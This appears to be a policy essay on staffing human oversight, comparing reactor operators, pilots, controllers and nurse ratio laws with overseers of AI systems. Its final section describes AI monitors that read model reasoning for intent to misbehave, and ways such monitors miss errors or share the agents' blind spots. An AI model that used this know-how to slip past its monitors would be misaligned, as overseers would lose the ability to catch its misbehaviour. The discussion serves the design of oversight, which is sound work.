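The job of evaluator inside an AI company is new, and few rules protect it. Some older monitoring jobs have kept good pay, long training and authority for decades, even though the people who do them rarely see a serious failure. Reactor operators and airline pilots are the clearest cases. Air traffic controllers have also kept their pay and authority, but the United States has too few of them.

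### Reactor operators

Operators at an American nuclear plant watch a reactor that may run steadily for more than a year between refuellings. Before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, federal rules required only one licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to the accident in 1983 by setting minimum crews, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift.

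The NRC's review criteria also call for enough licensed staff to fill five crews, or 20 people for one reactor. Five crews working 40 hours a week provide 200 hours of cover for a 168-hour week, which leaves about 16% of their time for training, holidays and illness. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to be trained but doesn't require spare staff to cover for them while they train.

Reactor operators have to requalify repeatedly. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, each requalification programme lasts up to 24 months, and the next one then begins. It includes a written exam and an annual operating test. Operators practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as control rods that won't move. They can use a simulator for whatever they can't try at the plant. Bainbridge recommended similar practice for people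 who rarely have to step in, though it can prepare them only for faults that somebody has thought of.

They also have unusual authority. In an emergency, staff may break a condition of the plant's licence if public safety immediately requires it, and a senior operator can approve this on the spot.

Owners of large plants can easily afford these crews. Suppose each licensed operator costs $200,000 a year including benefits, so 20 cost $4 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so its operators cost 1.3% of revenue. A 5-megawatt microreactor that runs as often and sells power at $100 per megawatt-hour earns about $3.9 million, less than the same crew would cost.

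Companies that design small reactors therefore want smaller crews. The NRC acknowledges that its 1983 numbers suit large reactors and may be too high or too low for other designs. Part 53, an optional set of rules issued in March 2026, lets developers propose their own minimum, which they must justify by analysing the operators' tasks. The NRC had already let one developer, NuScale, drop the engineer who normally advises the crew, based partly on a test of the proposed crew and on evidence that the design required less of its operators.

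Part 53 goes further for plants that can meet the safety criteria without human action. In the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, *Generally licensed reactor operators* gives a general licence to anyone whose job at such a plant may involve the controls. The employer trains and examines them, but *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, also in the eCFR, requires the NRC to approve the programme and operators who fail requalification to stop work until they pass. Someone must also continually monitor the reactor.

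The law firm Perkins Coie expects the change to reduce operating costs at some plants (*NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*). Another proposal, for microreactors, would allow remote and autonomous operation. Power Magazine reported that it could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet.

These cuts don't necessarily weaken oversight. If a reactor can shut down and cool itself without help, a smaller crew reduces safety only slightly. The developer has to show that the reactor can do this before it gets the smaller crew, whereas Uber removed its second operator without having to show anyone that one was enough. But many of these designs have little operating history, so the NRC must rely heavily on analysis and simulation.

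### Airline pilots

Airline pilots kept their standing after automation reduced the size of their crews. Many jets carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, until new cockpits automated most of that work. Pilots' unions in the United States fought to keep the third seat, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new jets safely. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet aeroplane and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. American airlines must also fly with at least two.

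Aircraft manufacturers now want one pilot to fly alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is.

Sleep is one obstacle, because people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experimental procedure therefore barred a woken pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, a rule that most participants in one simulator experiment found hard to obey. The lone pilot may also fall ill. In an earlier simulation, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice, and existing sensors are less reliable than a colleague, especially when the illness is subtle. Toilet breaks are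 also a problem, because the pilot has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this cross-checking in general.

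Among the more favourable results, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and the experiment was small. The manufacturers also hadn't given the researchers details of all the systems they planned. The study therefore doesn't establish that single-pilot cruising is dangerous, but the proposal failed because its supporters had to prove that it was safe.

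EASA now plans to develop the new cockpit technology in aircraft that still have two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if experience with those aircraft shows a safety benefit. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, wants to keep two pilots and doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. Its members have jobs to protect, but on the present evidence it agrees with EASA's own study.

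### Air traffic controllers

American air traffic controllers earned a median of about $145,000 in 2024. They have a strong union, and most work for the Federal Aviation Administration. Yet in 2025 the agency was about 3,000 controllers short of its target, and many controllers worked six-day weeks.

High pay can't fix such a shortage quickly, because new controllers usually need several years to qualify fully and all controllers must retire at 56. An earlier shortage began in 1981, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers, and the FAA took years to rebuild the workforce.

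When a control tower is short of staff, one controller may have to do two jobs. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, while one controller was handling both helicopters and planes. The National Transportation Safety Board put more weight on a helicopter route that ran too close to the path of landing aircraft, but also cited the workload of handling both.

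The FAA also responds to controller shortages by slowing traffic. In 2025 it limited flights at Newark airport partly because it had too few controllers. The software company that He and colleagues studied instead let the volume of code changes outgrow its capacity to review them.

### What these jobs share, and what AI oversight has

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots | US air traffic controllers | AI overseers |
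|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disasters | Three Mile Island | Crashes | Collisions | Some, such as car crashes; many harms are scattered and hard to trace |
| Licence | Individual; general at some new plants | Individual | Individual, plus certification at each facility | None for oversight; some hold a licence in their own profession |
| Legal minimum | Fixed crew, or one the NRC approves | Two pilots | Staffing targets, but no fixed crew in law | In the EU, two people for most biometric matches, once the rule applies |
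| Union | At many plants | Strong | Strong, but may not strike | Rare, and weak among raters |
| Employer's ability to pay | High at large plants | High enough for two pilots | Depends on government budgets | High at AI companies and banks; low at contractors that compete on price |

AI overseers have few of these protections. The one that many of their employers could provide at once is better pay.

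Reactor operators, pilots and controllers were chosen for this section because their jobs kept their standing, so some of what they have in common may not explain why. Federal meat inspectors have a union and a law that requires them to inspect every carcass, and the government still cut their numbers on the line. One difference that probably matters is that a passenger jet crash makes the news within minutes, whereas someone made ill by a chicken can rarely trace the illness to a particular bird. The NRC set its minimum crews after Three Mile Island, and Uber went back to two operators per car after the death in Tempe.

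If so, overseers of driverless cars are more likely to gain protection than overseers of insurance software. Wrongly refused claims may do as much harm in total, but they harm one patient at a time.

Good standing also doesn't guarantee good monitoring. The 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had secure, respected jobs, and most still drifted off their altitude when an instrument failed.

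### Nurse staffing laws as a test of legal minimums

The evidence on legal minimums is better for nursing, because researchers can compare hospitals that a law covers with similar hospitals that it doesn't. Nurses do much more than monitor, but part of their job is to notice early when a patient is getting worse.

On 1 July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland began requiring adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021, *RN4CAST Australia*). Before the law, nearly a third of nurses said they had too few staff to detect early signs of deterioration in patients.

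*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 exempt hospitals that treated similar patients. It used the records of about 232,000 patients from before the law and 257,000 from two years after it, along with surveys of about 17,000 nurses.

| Change after the law | 27 hospitals with minimum ratios | 28 exempt hospitals |
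|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | Down 11% | Up 7%, which could be chance |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | Up 6% |

In the hospitals with ratios, the odds of death fell by about 17% relative to the exempt hospitals (0.89 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.83), and patients' stays shortened by about 5% more.

Nurses in those hospitals had nearly one patient fewer on average, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2021), where some of the researchers worked. The researchers estimated that the law prevented 145 deaths, or roughly one for every 1,100 patients. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about A$70 million, more than twice the cost of the additional nurses. The result closest to an overseer's work is that, for each patient fewer per nurse, the odds that a nurse reported too little time to detect changes in patients fell by 13%.

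The state chose which hospitals to cover, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. About three in ten nurses answered the surveys, and McHugh and colleagues could measure staffing reliably in only 36 of the 55 hospitals. The direct link between a hospital's staffing and its death rate was barely statistically significant.

Evidence from California, which passed a staffing law in 1999, is weaker. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) found that the law raised staffing but found no evidence that it made patients safer. *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?* (Raja, 2023) followed hospitals for longer. Hospitals that had been below the legal minimum gave each patient 58 more minutes of nursing a day. They also used younger nurses and nurses with lower-level licenses, and closed 14% of their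 beds. Heart-attack patients went home 5% sooner without returning more often, but no fewer of them died in hospital.

The reduction in their stays grew from 2.6% within a year of the law to 6.9% three years after it. Raja suggests that nurses improved as they gained experience. A law that suddenly required many more AI overseers would probably also bring in beginners, so an evaluation after one year could miss most of the benefit.

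Results for nursing homes are worse still. In 2018, California raised its minimum staffing from 3.2 to 3.5 hours of care per resident per day. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) found that homes added about 11 minutes per resident per day. Only 3 of 13 quality measures improved, even by a lenient statistical standard under which chance alone would produce about one.

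Atkin (2025), a policy brief, concludes that there is "ample evidence" that minimum nurse staffing has positive results. Evidence from Queensland supports this, but the Californian studies don't show that it reduces deaths. Legal minimums usually lead employers to provide more staff. Whether patients benefit seems to depend on how large the increase is, who fills the new posts and what the staff can do with the time.

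A government can also withdraw a staffing minimum. In 2024 the US government adopted a rule requiring nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of care per resident per day and to always have a registered nurse on site. The requirements were due to phase in from 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare, but the responsible federal agency cancelled them before then in *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025).

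### Making AI oversight a licensed occupation

One proposal is to give AI overseers the same licence, required training, limit on how many systems each person watches, and legal right to stop those systems that reactor operators have. Parts of this idea have recent support. Gaube and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that organisations must formally assign and train their overseers, and Hallsworth suggested setting recommended limits on how many AI systems one person supervises, though neither asked for a licence.

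The best argument for a licence is that careful employers are at a competitive disadvantage. A contractor that gives its raters 30 minutes per task will lose business to one that allows 15. A legal minimum applies to both, so neither can win business by allowing less time. Licensed overseers would also have a reason to refuse unsafe instructions, because they could lose their licence as well as their current job. They could tell a manager that the law forbids them to watch 40 agents at once, which a rater on a short contract can't do.

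Cost is the main objection. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, or $750,000 a year at $150,000 each. If the law allowed six agents per overseer, oversight would cost $125,000 a year per agent, which would make many uses of AI pointless. At 40 agents per overseer it would cost $18,750, but the overseer might no longer be able to follow them all. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one agent, since a company could replace six agents with one that starts 20 helpers.

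A licence may also certify the wrong thing. A 2015 White House report found that most research had not shown occupational licensing to improve quality or safety. Air Force missile officers had excellent test scores partly because they cheated. Existing certificates in AI governance don't require candidates to find an error in a running system.

Reactor operators avoid much of this problem because they train and take tests on simulators of their own plant. AI overseers could take similar tests, with planted errors, on the system they will watch. The examiners would first have to decide what to test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. Someone who is good at taking over a stalled car could still be bad at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

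The tests would also go out of date quickly. A reactor stays much the same for decades, but a company may replace its AI model several times within one 24-month requalification cycle. Licensing therefore looks most practical for a small number of posts where the system is fairly stable and a mistake could kill people, such as staff who can drive cars remotely. It would be a poor fit for the hundreds of thousands of people who check the work of coding agents.

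### Requiring institutions to justify a system first

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws which rely on human overseers often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made the following argument:

1. Governments allow public agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
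2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as recognising which recommendations are wrong.
3. The policies therefore leave the algorithm's faults in place while making it look safe enough to use. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the overseer.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of human oversight works in practice. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

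Under this rule, a regulator would have asked Cigna for evidence that doctors who spent seconds on a batch of denials could find the wrong ones, instead of asking whether a doctor had signed each one. Cigna could hardly have produced that evidence. The organisers of the Swedish breast-screening trial could now show that their combination of software and radiologists finds more cancers. Green's second step is too pessimistic for their case, but his rule would handle it correctly because it requires evidence about each system rather than a general assumption that oversight works or fails.

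Aviation already works much like this. In 2025, manufacturers had to show that flying with one pilot awake was as safe as flying with two, and EASA did not accept a promise that the remaining pilot would be careful. On AI, Gaube and colleagues cite Green's work to argue that human oversight may sometimes be impossible, but they focus more on designing better oversight than on deciding which systems to refuse.

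The main objection is that a review before use misses failures that appear later. Suppose a hospital tests a system on n cases and finds no serious failures. The true failure rate p could still be as high as the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 3,000 test cases without a serious failure, the system might still fail in one case out of 1,000. If it makes a million decisions a year, it could cause 1,000 serious failures annually. The test cases may also differ from later ones. A review of Waymo's remote staff on a normal day would not have predicted the queue of requests during the San Francisco power cut. An employer can also change the oversight after approval.

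Approvals that expire, or lapse whenever the employer changes the staffing or the model, would help, but introducing a system gradually would help more. EASA wants the new cockpit technology to be shown to work while two pilots are still there to catch its mistakes, which protects passengers and produces evidence from real flights. A hospital could likewise keep its normal number of radiologists for the first year of an AI tool. The tool would save no labour that year, so some hospitals would not adopt it, and their patients might lose a real benefit.

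### AI monitors with expert human auditors

Other AI systems could also do most of the monitoring, scoring every output for signs of trouble so that a small team of experts can examine the most suspicious ones. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended using one version of this alongside other safety methods. In their version, monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and look for signs that it intends to misbehave. They warned that this would miss some misbehaviour. Agarwal and colleagues' 2026 work on fact-checking gave some support to a related approach, in which people decide only the cases where the AI is least certain.

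An AI monitor doesn't get bored and can read everything the agents write. It can also help people catch far more errors with the same number of checks. Suppose agents produce 100,000 outputs, 100 of which contain a serious error. People have time to check 1,000 outputs, and they catch 60% of the errors in the ones they check.

| How people choose the 1,000 outputs | Errors among them | Errors people catch |
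|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.6 |
| The monitor's most suspicious, if it ranks 80 of the 100 errors there | 80 | 48 |

People catch 80 times as many errors for the same effort. They also find an error in about one of every 12 outputs they check, instead of one in 1,000, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Because there are so few checks to do, the employer could afford to hire experts and give them time. The Swedish trial successfully used a version of this arrangement, in which software decided which mammograms needed two radiologists.

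But the monitor in this example leaves 20 errors among the 99,000 outputs it rated as less suspicious. To find out how many it misses, the experts have to audit some of those too. A random sample of 1,000 would contain

1,000 × 20 ÷ 99,000 ≈ 0.2 errors,

and the experts would catch 0.12 of an error on average, or about one in every eight audits. A manager would see a highly paid team spend weeks finding nothing. The pressure to cut the team's time, replace it with cheaper staff or drop the audit would be the same pressure that wore down the original overseers, and stronger, because the salaries are higher and the errors rarer.

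The auditors' skill may also fade. If they review only what the monitor flags, they will get no practice on the kinds of error it misses. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their weaknesses, in which case the auditors would get no practice on the errors that both systems tend to miss.

Employers can measure how often a monitor misses errors by planting 1,000 known ones among the outputs and counting how many it flags. This costs less than waiting for real misses and takes no human attention once somebody has written the errors. Auditors could then spend their time inventing new kinds of failure and investigating the ones that got through. This work produces visible results even when the agents rarely fail, so it is easier to justify in a budget and probably more interesting to do. It still requires people who know the field well enough to think of mistakes that neither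 the agents nor the monitor would catch, and an employer who wants to hear about them.
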